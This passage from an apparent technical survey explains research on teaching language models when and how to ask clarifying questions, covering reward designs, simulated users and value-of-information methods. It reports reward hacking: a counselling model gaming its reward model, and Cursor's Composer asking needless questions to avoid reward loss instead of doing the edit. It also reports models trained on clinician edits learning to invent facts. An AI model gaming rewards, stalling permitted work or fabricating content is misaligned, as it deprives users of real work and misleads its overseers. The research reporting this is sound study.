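| Programming: tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

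Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model, but the absolute gains are modest. In mathematics, for example, CollabLLM solved eight more problems out of 200. Interactivity scores rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in the writing task, but training had rewarded interactivity directly.

The improvement seems to come from looking ahead. In the writing task, a reward with the same three parts but no simulated future gave worse results than CollabLLM's reward. In the tokenizer example, the full reward strongly favoured the question, because the user's answers led to a program that passed every test.

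### The study with real writers

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They made some notes and had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, rating the interaction after every three. At the end, they rated the document and the whole experience. All ratings were from 1 to 10.

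Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good (9 or above), compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. Wu and colleagues report this difference of 17.6 percentage points as a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. The averages were closer together. In an article for Microsoft, they put the average gain over the best alternative at 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction.

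People finished 10.4% sooner with CollabLLM than with the original model, saving about two minutes. They finished 15.6% sooner than with the prompted assistant, which was the slowest of the three even though it also asked questions. One user of the prompted assistant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". So asking more often is not enough to save people time. Some CollabLLM users complained too, including one who had to repeat information.

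The study says less about whether good questions let people stop earlier, because everyone had to complete eight exchanges.

### Learning the simulated user's habits

A model that practises with only one simulated user may learn what works with that user, as the fruit-collecting networks did. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by training with one simulated user and testing with another. The risk is greater if the simulation is too easy. Language models that play users tend to write simple, direct messages, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) illustrates with a coding problem.

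Suh and colleagues followed the protocol of CollabLLM's user study and gave their role-playing user instructions similar to CollabLLM's. People liked the assistant trained with this role-playing user no better than the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing user more realistic, and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of real user requests.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
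|---|---|
| Role-playing throughout | 55% |
| Role-playing after a real opening message | 60% |
| Role-playing with varied personalities | 61% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% |

Using a larger language model to role-play the user made no significant difference, but using a larger fine-tuned model as the user raised the win rate to 75%. This suggests that realistic simulated users for training depend more on records of real conversations than on better role-playing.

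CollabLLM nevertheless helped real people after training with a role-playing user. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant than CollabLLM did and scored each conversation once, at the end, whereas CollabLLM scores every reply. Their results don't overturn CollabLLM's, but they suggest that it could have gained more from training with a better role-playing user.

Realistic conversations still don't help if the reward itself is easy to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned which replies clinical psychologists prefer. When they trained the model on single replies, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. They then trained it on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient,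 rewarding the average score of its replies. The reward kept rising, but an independent measure of counselling quality rose and then fell.

Among the habits that the model exploited were asking several questions in one message and framing questions as a choice between options. Either can be useful in a particular conversation, but the reward model rewarded them in every conversation. Baldo and colleagues had another language model look for such habits during training and write penalties for them. With these penalties, the quality of the counselling stayed high.

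CollabLLM's reward should be harder to exploit because part of it depends on whether the finished work matches a reference, a check the engagement score lacks.

### Needless questions and lucky guesses

CollabLLM's instructions for judging interactivity give the top grade only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the reward uses the same three grades, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, moving up one grade raises it as much as saving 1,000 tokens in programming or mathematics, or 5,000 in writing, where the penalty per token is smaller. A model could therefore increase its reward by asking a question that adds nothing to the final result.

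CollabLLM's conversations became shorter in all three test tasks, so it didn't simply learn to chat. In a test on questions about short stories, a task it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%, which suggests that it sometimes asks needlessly.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, leave engagement out and put an explicit price on each question:

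$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot \text{questions} - \beta \cdot \text{words in the answer}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty per word, and accuracy is an F1 score from 0 to 100. In the earlier example, where a user gives up after a wrong guess, a question adds 50 points of accuracy, so the assistant should ask whenever $\alpha$, the penalty per question, is below 50. The prompt includes both penalties, so one trained model can ask freely when the user is at a desk and rarely when the user is driving. The assistant can also list answers for several interpretations, which may be better than asking if $\beta$ is small.

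Berant and colleagues also address a problem with training on pairs of replies. CollabLLM scores each reply for one user's goal, so a guess that happens to suit that user scores higher than a question. Suppose the guess is right 60% of the time and asking still leads to success 90% of the time. Asking has the higher average score, 0.8 against 0.6, but the guess is preferred in 60% of the pairs, and DPO doesn't account for how much better the preferred reply scored. Berant and colleagues instead look for the sequence of actions with the best average result across all interpretations of a query, so a lucky guess has less influence.

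On a mix of ambiguous and clear queries, the trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, asked a question in about 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that was only prompted, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. On ambiguous questions about company finances, the original Gemma model scored 52 if it always answered directly and 63 if it always asked first. After training, it scored 66 and asked only 43% of the time. Some of that gain came from training also improving the model's answers.

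However, the penalties are part of the input. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer from a user's behaviour how much a question bothers them.

### SpeakRL: rewarding the question itself

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of turn-level credit. It rewards the quality of a question directly, without simulating what happens after it. The model first reasons privately about what is unclear, then writes a question in a marked section of its output. It earns up to one point for using this format and another if a language-model judge rates the question as good. The judge checks whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the conversation and helps move the task forward.

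The researchers created 25,000 training conversations about ambiguous requests, such as booking a hotel or a train. In tests with a simulated user, a small Qwen model completed 46.2% of tasks after training, up from 25.6%. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, even though the training reward didn't include task success or conversation length.

Judging the questions may not have been necessary. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of conversations about the same goal, one where the assistant asked for clarification and succeeded and one where it didn't ask and failed. That model completed 45.7% of tasks, and the difference from SpeakRL is well within the variation between runs. Training on these pairs seems to have helped almost as much as training with the judge.

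Another gap in SpeakRL's reward is that the judge gives zero when the model asks nothing, even if the request is already clear. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise unnecessary questions and that a model could learn to ask long or repetitive ones. The shorter conversations suggest that this didn't happen in their tests, but the test tasks came from the same collection of dialogues as the training data.

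Two later reward designs address this gap. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards questions only if the final answer is correct. *When and What to Ask* (2026) scores questions against a checklist of the information missing from each request. A question scores 1 if it covers every missing item, 0.8 if it covers only some, and -0.8 if it covers none. Answering before the final turn scores -2, which strongly discourages early guesses. The researchers had this checklist because they created the requests by degrading complete ones, but no such list exists for an ordinary user's request.

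## Drafts shown for revision: ColBench, SWEET-RL and CIGAsk

People who can't list everything they want in advance can often say what is wrong with a draft. ColBench, a set of tasks that Zhou, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *SWEET-RL* (2025), tests whether a language model can use such comments. It has two kinds of task, with about 10,000 training tasks of each. In both, the model has up to ten exchanges with a simulated partner that has access to the finished result.

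In the programming tasks, the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from a short description. It can ask questions of its partner, a large Llama model that can read the reference code and answers briefly in words. The agent earns 1 if its function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

In the web-design tasks, the agent writes about 100 lines of HTML and shows the partner a picture of the page. The partner, a model that can process images, compares the picture with the target page and describes the differences. The reward, between 0 and 1, is the similarity between the final page and the target, measured with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers.

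### Ten drafts of one web page

One exchange starts with a request for a playful page for a creative agency, with a diagonal grid, a logo in the top left corner and a prominent button. The agent submits a first draft with questions about the agency's name, logo and colours. The partner can see only the picture, so it answers none of the questions. It says the target has centred text, a light grey background, a purple header and a purple button. The agent changes the text, background and button, and submits a second draft.

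This continues until the agent has written ten drafts and received nine comments. Zhou and colleagues point out that their trained agent starts with a rough page to get broad comments and leaves small changes to the end.

But the partner's comments contradict each other. It describes the target's button as purple in four comments and blue in three. It says the text is centred, then right-aligned, then centred again, and later left-aligned. The agent follows each comment, so some of its revisions undo earlier ones. A person looking at a fixed target would probably be more consistent, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have only a general idea of what they want.

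### One score for ten turns

At the end of the task, the agent receives a single score, which doesn't show which drafts or questions helped. In one programming task, the function has to decide whether a government should recognise a tribe. An untrained agent asked how to define the required ancestry ratio and learned that the threshold was 25%. It then got other details wrong and failed the task. Training on the final score alone would discourage the useful question along with the faulty code. When a conversation succeeds, its pointless questions get credit too, as in STaR-GATE.

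An agent can also score well while asking too few questions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compared simulated users and found that some disclosed too much. In successful conversations with these users, agents asked 0.26 fewer questions on average and made about one fewer tool call, for the same reward. Training on those conversations would reinforce habits that may fail with users who don't volunteer information.

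### A critic that sees the solution

SWEET-RL uses a second model, the critic, to give each turn its own score. The critic can read the reference solution during training, but the agent never sees it. Training has two stages.

The first stage trains the critic on pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. Let $h_t$ be the conversation before turn $t$, $m_t$ the agent's message and $c$ the reference solution. The critic gives the message a score $A(h_t, m_t, c)$, which should show how much better it is than the agent's average message at that point. Training maximises

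$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A(h_t^+, m_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A(h_t^-, m_t^-, c)\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse conversations, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the sums of the turn scores. Nobody labels individual turns. The critic has to learn, over thousands of pairs, which messages tend to appear in the better conversations.

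In the programming tasks, the critic is itself a language model, and its score is the average change in the log-probability of each token compared with the model it started from:

$$A(h_t, m_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{critic}}(m_t^l \mid h_t, m_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t^l \mid h_t, m_t^{1:l-1}, c)}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the message. The critic uses the reference code to estimate whether an answer will matter, so it gives a question about duplicates in a list a high score if the code allows duplicates.

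The second stage trains the agent. At each turn, it writes 16 possible messages and the critic ranks them. The program picks one message at random from the top half, $m^+$, and one from the bottom half, $m^-$. DPO then trains the agent on this pair by maximising

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta' \log \frac{\pi(m^+ \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^+ \mid h_t)} - \beta' \log \frac{\pi(m^- \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^- \mid h_t)}\Big).$$

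This formula contains no $c$, so the trained agent can work without the solution. The second stage also needs no new conversations, whereas CollabLLM simulates several continuations for every reply it scores.

Zhou and colleagues compared SWEET-RL with two simpler methods that use the same recorded conversations. Rejection fine-tuning imitates the successful conversations. Multi-turn DPO compares whole conversations without using a critic. All three methods started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

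| Agent | Functions that pass all tests | Web pages closer to the target than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, one reply only | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama 8B, several turns | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| With rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| With multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| With SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Llama 70B, several turns | 35.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, several turns | 40.4% | 50.0% |

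Being able to ask questions more than tripled the untrained model's success rate in programming. SWEET-RL then brought the small model level with GPT-4o, a much larger model. It also raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 35.0% to 45.6%, compared with 41.8% for multi-turn DPO.

The improvement depends on the reference solution. Without it, the critic produced an agent that succeeded 31.2% of the time, worse than multi-turn DPO, which uses no critic. The critic also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO. The win rate for web pages depends only on CLIP's measure of similarity, and nobody asked people whether they liked the pages.

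### The value of one answer

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, scores a question without training a critic. It measures how much the user's answer raises the probability of the correct result. If $y^*$ is the correct answer to the original query, $h$ the conversation including the user's reply $u$, and $h \setminus u$ the same conversation with that reply removed, the gain is

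$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u).$$

STaR-GATE used a similar probability to choose between whole conversations. CIGAsk uses it to score individual questions.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists a figure for each of two years. A prompted model asked for more context, got a restatement of the query and answered wrongly. CIGAsk's model asked which period the user meant, and the reply led it to the right figure. If that reply raised the probability of the right figure from 30% to 90%, the gain would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the reply to a vague question raised it only to 31%, the gain would be about 0.03.

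A frozen copy of a model calculates these probabilities, so the standard stays the same as the agent learns. When Li and colleagues used the agent being trained instead, its F1 score on financial queries fell from 79.5 to 60.7 out of 100.

The gain applies only to questions the model asks, so CIGAsk also scores the decision whether to ask. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query. It gets no bonus for answering a clear query directly.

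For each query, the agent produces five conversations, and training compares them with each other. The advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages each token $t$ in conversation $i$, is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \beta A_{i,t}^{\text{int}}, \qquad \beta = 1.$$

The outcome term $A_i^{\text{out}}$ covers the bonus and the accuracy of the final answer, and applies to the whole conversation. The question term $A_{i,t}^{\text{int}}$ applies only where the model asked a question, and is computed from the gain multiplied by 0.3. Both terms measure how many standard deviations a reward lies from the group's average.

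Suppose the query about the loss is ambiguous and the five conversations turn out as follows.

| Conversation | Outcome reward | Outcome term | Question term | Total for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question, right answer | 1.3 | 1.78 | 0.71 | 2.49 |
| Useful question, wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Vague question, wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.07 | −1.41 | −1.35 |
| No question, wrong answer (two conversations) | −0.3 | −0.96 | – | – |

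Although the second and third conversations have the same outcome, training encourages the useful question and discourages the vague one, which a single score at the end can't do.

### How well CIGAsk's questions work

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model could ask up to three questions per conversation. They first fine-tuned each one on about 1,300 example conversations. They used GPT-4o, without further training, as the simulated user. It had access to the user's intended meaning, but they instructed it not to give numbers, to answer only what the model asked, and to push back on vague questions. These rules make the simulated user less likely to give away the answer.

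The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 queries about company finances.

| Version | F1 | Asks when the query is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 48.1 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 68.3 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and question reward | 73.6 | 17% | 4% |
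| Final answer and bonus | 74.4 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk (all three) | 79.5 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus mainly teaches the model when to ask, and the question reward improves what it asks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.3. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Asking questions on 26% of clear queries leads to many needless questions, because only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test queries have the same mix, about six in ten questions would go to users whose query was already clear. The same method applied to Gemma 2 asked questions on about 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones, which would reduce that share to about one in six. The amount of needless asking therefore depends heavily on the base model.

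The score also depends on the model that simulates the user. It fell only slightly, to 78.3, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in that role, but to 67.7 with a 3-billion-parameter one. In a manual check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply fitted the intended meaning only once, so a good question did little to raise the score.

### A stated price for each question

CIGAsk's bonus is the same for every user, so the trained model can't be adjusted for someone who hates interruptions. Berant and colleagues allow this adjustment through penalties in the prompt. In training, the penalty for a question was 0, 2 or 20 points of accuracy, and the model could ask at most one question per query.

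At prices not used in training, its asking rates fell between those for the neighbouring prices. This suggests that it learned something about the size of the number, which a user could adjust to change how often it asks.

The control is less precise for individual queries. Berant and colleagues looked for cases where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether a question was worth asking. The trained model made the right change in 62% of these cases for financial queries and 45% for general-knowledge queries, compared with 2–3% for the same model without training. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that was only prompted, asked questions in fewer conversations as the penalty rose, falling from 34% to 22%. But it lost reward because it too often listed answers to several interpretations.

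Using the same Gemma model as Berant and colleagues, Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on the financial queries and questions about far more of the ambiguous ones (81% against 43%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 43% is an average over all the penalties for asking, including those at which the model should rarely ask, and the two groups tested on different mixes of queries.

### What these methods need

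The trained models don't need a reference solution once they are in use, but developers can train them this way only on tasks that come with information an ordinary user's request lacks.

| Method | What training needs |
|---|---|
| SWEET-RL | A reference solution, and a final score for each conversation |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer, the intended meaning, and a label for whether the query is ambiguous |
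| Berant and colleagues | Every plausible meaning of a query, with its correct answer |

For someone with a full disk, the closest thing to a reference solution is a list of the files they are willing to lose. If that list existed, the assistant wouldn't need to ask. Developers can create this information for artificial tasks, but then the model learns from artificial users. Suh and colleagues also compared training on simulated conversations with ordinary training on single replies, which can at least start from real conversations. Only training with their most human-like simulated user consistently matched or beat training on single replies.

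In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score questions without using the correct answer. They replace the user's reply with "No information found" and measure how much less probable the agent's next message becomes. A question scores higher if the reply changes what the agent does. This gives some credit to what they call "honorable failures", conversations in which the agent asked well but still failed. The method gives question scores more weight when all the conversations in a group end with the same final score. It beat comparable training methods by 14–16% in tests that included ColBench.

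But a misleading reply can change the agent's next message as much as a helpful one. InfoPO relies on the final score to correct for this, so it still needs some way to judge the result.

### Learning from real corrections

Real users already give a lot of revision feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the messages in a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried a request again and added feedback, such as asking for more detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%.

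Their method turns each of these messages into a training example without needing a reference solution. A model rewrites the unsatisfactory answer using the feedback, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Ten people compared answers and preferred the trained model's to the original Llama 8B's 73% of the time. However, Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with Llama's, so a user's complaint might concern a fault that the new answer didn't have.

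Much of the feedback was also unhelpful. Training on all the rewrites improved the model's win rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 when a reward model first filtered out the poor ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared answers a strong model wrote from scratch with answers it wrote using the user's feedback on an earlier answer. A reward model scored the answer written with feedback higher in only 44% of comparisons when it was given the feedback, and in 9% when it wasn't. The users might have judged differently, since they knew what they had meant.

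*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had already read the user's next message. The method does not use rewrites. Like CIGAsk, it compares probabilities with and without the user's words, but it does not need a correct answer.

An edited draft seems even better than a comment, because the user supplies the finished text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to learn from edits. No single method was always best, and a combination worked best in two domains, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

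Training on edits can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 notes that an AI product had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added information the model had no access to, such as a recent test result. Training a model to reproduce these notes teaches it to make up such information.

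To test this, the researchers created realistic edits to hospital summaries and trained three small models on them. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and found that the untrained model's summaries were better supported by the records in eight cases. When the researchers first removed the additions that the records didn't support, the trained model's summaries were supported as well as the untrained model's, or better, in nine cases. GPT-5.5 produced the edits using real clinicians' summaries, so the result still needs to be confirmed with real edits.

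The filter removes information that the model could have obtained by asking. A clinician who keeps adding the latest blood test has shown that the model should ask for it. Jeong and colleagues didn't try to train a model to ask, but the edits in their study seem a natural source of examples.

### Asking to avoid a bad score

The coding company Cursor trains its models on users' reactions while they work. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains it on whether people accept or reject its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours. In tests with users, Composer's edits stayed in the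 code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. It couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Asking was safer even when the answer wouldn't help, much as standing still was safer for the Minecraft assistant trained with standard PPO.

Composer's developers want it to ask about ambiguous requests, but the original reward gave it no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Its editing rate would have dropped sharply if they hadn't noticed this and changed the reward.

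At the time, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that future agents will work in the background for hours and that users will judge the complete result. Feedback would be rarer and clearer, but each judgment would again cover many decisions.

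## REVOIR: calculating whether a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) in September 2026. Whenever the assistant has to respond, REVOIR estimates the reward from acting now and the reward from asking first, and picks the option with the higher estimate. Changing the penalty for asking a question changes how often it asks. It runs on an ordinary language model and involves no training, whereas Composer asked questions because its training reward had made editing riskier than asking.

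### Ask first, or act and be corrected?

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "share the budget with Sam". The company has two Sams, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means Sam in finance and a 40% chance that they mean Sam in sales. Sharing the file with the right Sam is worth 1, and each question the user answers or correction they make subtracts 0.1.

| Situation | Act first | Ask first |
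|---|---|---|
| The action is final | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| The user can correct it | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96 | 0.9 |
| The user can correct it, but a wrong action does 0.3 of harm | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 0.84 | 0.9 |

If the assistant gets only one try, it should ask. If the user can reply "no, the other Sam", it should guess, because every user would have to answer a question but only 40% would have to correct a guess, making the average penalty for corrections 0.04. But if the wrong Sam reads confidential figures before the user steps in, taking back the file doesn't undo the harm, so asking is better again.

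In general, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier reading, $c_q$ the cost of a question, $c_c$ the cost of a correction and $h$ the harm from a wrong action. When the user can correct mistakes, the assistant should ask first if

$$c_q < (1-p)(c_c + h).$$

With the numbers above, asking becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds 0.15.

The second row of the table also assumes that the user notices every mistake. If some users never find out that the wrong Sam has the file, acting first is worth less than 0.96. Its value falls below 0.9 when users miss more than one mistake in six.

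### The formulas

Ronald Howard set out the theory behind this calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966), and decision theorists have used it ever since. Let $V(b)$ be the expected reward of the best action under the belief $b$, and let $b'$ be the belief after the user answers question $q$. The value of information is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}\,[V(b')] - V(b).$$

When the action is final, the question about Sam has a value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking leaves a gain of 0.3, which is the difference between the two entries in the first row. A question's value is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

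Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend this to actions that the user can correct. Let $G(a,\theta)$ be how well action $a$ serves someone with the hidden goal $\theta$, and let $C$ be the cost to the user of a message or action. The immediate reward of acting is

$$R^{\text{act}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,[G(a,\theta)] - C(a).$$

The full value of acting adds what the assistant can earn after a correction:

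$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R^{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\,[R^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{correction})].$$

The second term is zero if the user accepts the result, and it disappears entirely if the action is final. The value of asking is the value of acting on the answer, minus the cost of the exchange:

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\,[V^{\text{act}}(b')] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer}).$$

REVOIR asks if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$ and acts otherwise.

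### Running the calculation with a language model

Someone could work this out on paper for the two Sams. For an ordinary request, a language model has to estimate the possible meanings, their probabilities and the rewards, because nobody supplies them. For example, the test query "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film, in which Edmund Gwenn played the part, or the 1994 remake, in which Richard Attenborough did. REVOIR handles such a query as follows.

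1. Propose meanings. The model lists up to five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the belief.
2. Write questions. The model suggests five questions it could ask.
3. Simulate the answers. For each question, the model plays a user with each of the five meanings in mind, which makes 25 simulated answers.
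4. Estimate the reward. After each simulated answer, the model updates the belief, writes the reply it would then give, and judges how well that reply serves each possible meaning.
5. Subtract the costs and compare. The program averages over the meanings, finds the best question, and compares its value with the value of replying now.

If REVOIR asks, it waits for the real answer and starts again from the first step.

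REVOIR doesn't need the correct answers or reference solutions that CIGAsk and SWEET-RL needed for training, because the model judges its own possible replies. However, a mistake in that judgement directly affects the decision about whether to ask. The calculation also takes more computation. With a small Llama model, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per conversation at its lowest-compute setting, compared with 2,600 for ReAct, a common way of prompting agents to write a thought before each action.

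REVOIR estimates how likely a correction is by subtracting the largest probability in its belief from 1, rather than simulating whether each user would object. This shortcut gives the right answer for the two Sams, 40%. But a reply to the Santa query that named both actors would satisfy people asking about either film, and REVOIR would still predict that many of them will object.

### A question whose answer changes nothing

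Like OPEN, many systems choose questions by expected information gain. In terms of the assistant's belief, this is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(b')],$$

where $H$ is again entropy in bits. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require anyone to define a reward, but it treats all uncertainty as equally important.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to order a taxi to the airport. The assistant doesn't know whether the trip is for work or a holiday, and considers the two equally likely. It is 90% sure that the flight leaves from terminal 1, and the only other possibility is terminal 2. The purpose of the trip is unrelated to the terminal. Getting the taxi to the right terminal is worth 1, and the booking is final.

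| Question | Information gain | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this trip for work or a holiday?" | 1 bit | 0 |
| "Which terminal do you need?" | 0.47 bits | 0.1 |

An assistant that maximises information gain asks about the holiday, even though the answer wouldn't change where the taxi goes. The question about the terminal gives less than half as much information but prevents one wrong journey in ten, so it is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.1, on a scale where a wrong journey counts as 1.

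Information gain is a special case of REVOIR's calculation. If the reward for acting is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant assigns to the true goal, the assistant's only task is to become certain of that goal. The difference in value between asking and acting then equals the information gain, provided that asking carries no penalty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this version, called REIGN, to compare with REVOIR.

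Another common rule is to ask until the assistant is confident enough, but the right level of confidence depends on the stakes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 and naming the right disease was worth 10. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure in both cases, and asking a question that would settle the matter subtracts 0.1 from the score. The answer would raise the expected score by 0.05 for the animal and 0.5 for the disease, so the assistant should ask only about the disease. If it asked only when it was less than 90% sure, it would ask in neither case, and with a higher threshold it might ask in both.

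The method Dong and colleagues tested is close to REVOIR, but it assumes that actions are final and allows only questions with a fixed set of answers. They also tried it on flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand.

People also seem to consider how much they could lose. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) predicted that uncertainty would matter most to people when a mistake would have serious consequences. Their model uses expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the two Sams, expected regret is 0.4 when the action is final. In two experiments, people tended to ask for clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

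### Battleship: good questions, wasted answers

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), Grand, Pepe and colleagues combined information gain with a test of whether the answer would help. They adapted the board game Battleship for two players, a Captain and a Spotter. The Captain has to sink hidden ships on an 8-by-8 grid with at most 40 shots and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The Spotter, who can see the ships, answers the questions.

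The program keeps a sample of boards that fit everything the Captain has learned. It translates each possible question into a short piece of code and runs it on every board in the sample. A question is most informative when the answer is "yes" for about half of the boards. The program picks the question with the highest information gain. It then multiplies the expected chance of a hit after the answer by 0.95 and compares the result with the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 40% chance now and an expected 50% chance after the answer, the Captain asks, because 47.5% is higher than 40%. If the answer wouldn't improve the next shot, the Captain shoots.

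The researchers added these parts separately to two language models. Choosing more informative questions almost eliminated pointless ones, which had made up 18.5% of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small model. But F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately and completely the Captain hits the ships, rose by only 0.02 to 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and its win rate against human players rose from 8% to 82%.

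The models had been asking reasonable questions and then failing to use the answers. STaR-GATE's results pointed to the same weakness. This fits the theory, since a question has no value if the player will shoot at the same square whatever the answer.

The unaided weaker models also used nearly all 15 questions, mostly at the start. The 42 human players and GPT-5 asked about eight questions and saved some for later. GPT-5 gained little from the program's questions or shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest it may already use similar strategies internally.

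Information gain is a sensible way to choose questions in Battleship because almost everything the Captain could learn about the board helps with aiming. But an assistant handling a user's request, such as booking a taxi, could learn a great deal about the user without doing the task any better.

### Ambiguous questions with two endings

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual queries like the one about Santa. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with one meaning in mind. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, and a language-model judge scored its final answer.

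They ran the test under two rules. Under one, the conversation ended after the assistant's first answer. Under the other, the user decided when to stop and could send up to five corrections. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with scores converted to a 100-point scale. REVOIR and REIGN used the same message penalty settings.

| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Score |
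|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 49.5 | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 54.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 56.8 |
| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 52.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 54.1 |
| REIGN (information gain) | 2.0 | 52.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 56.0 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 53.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 56.4 |

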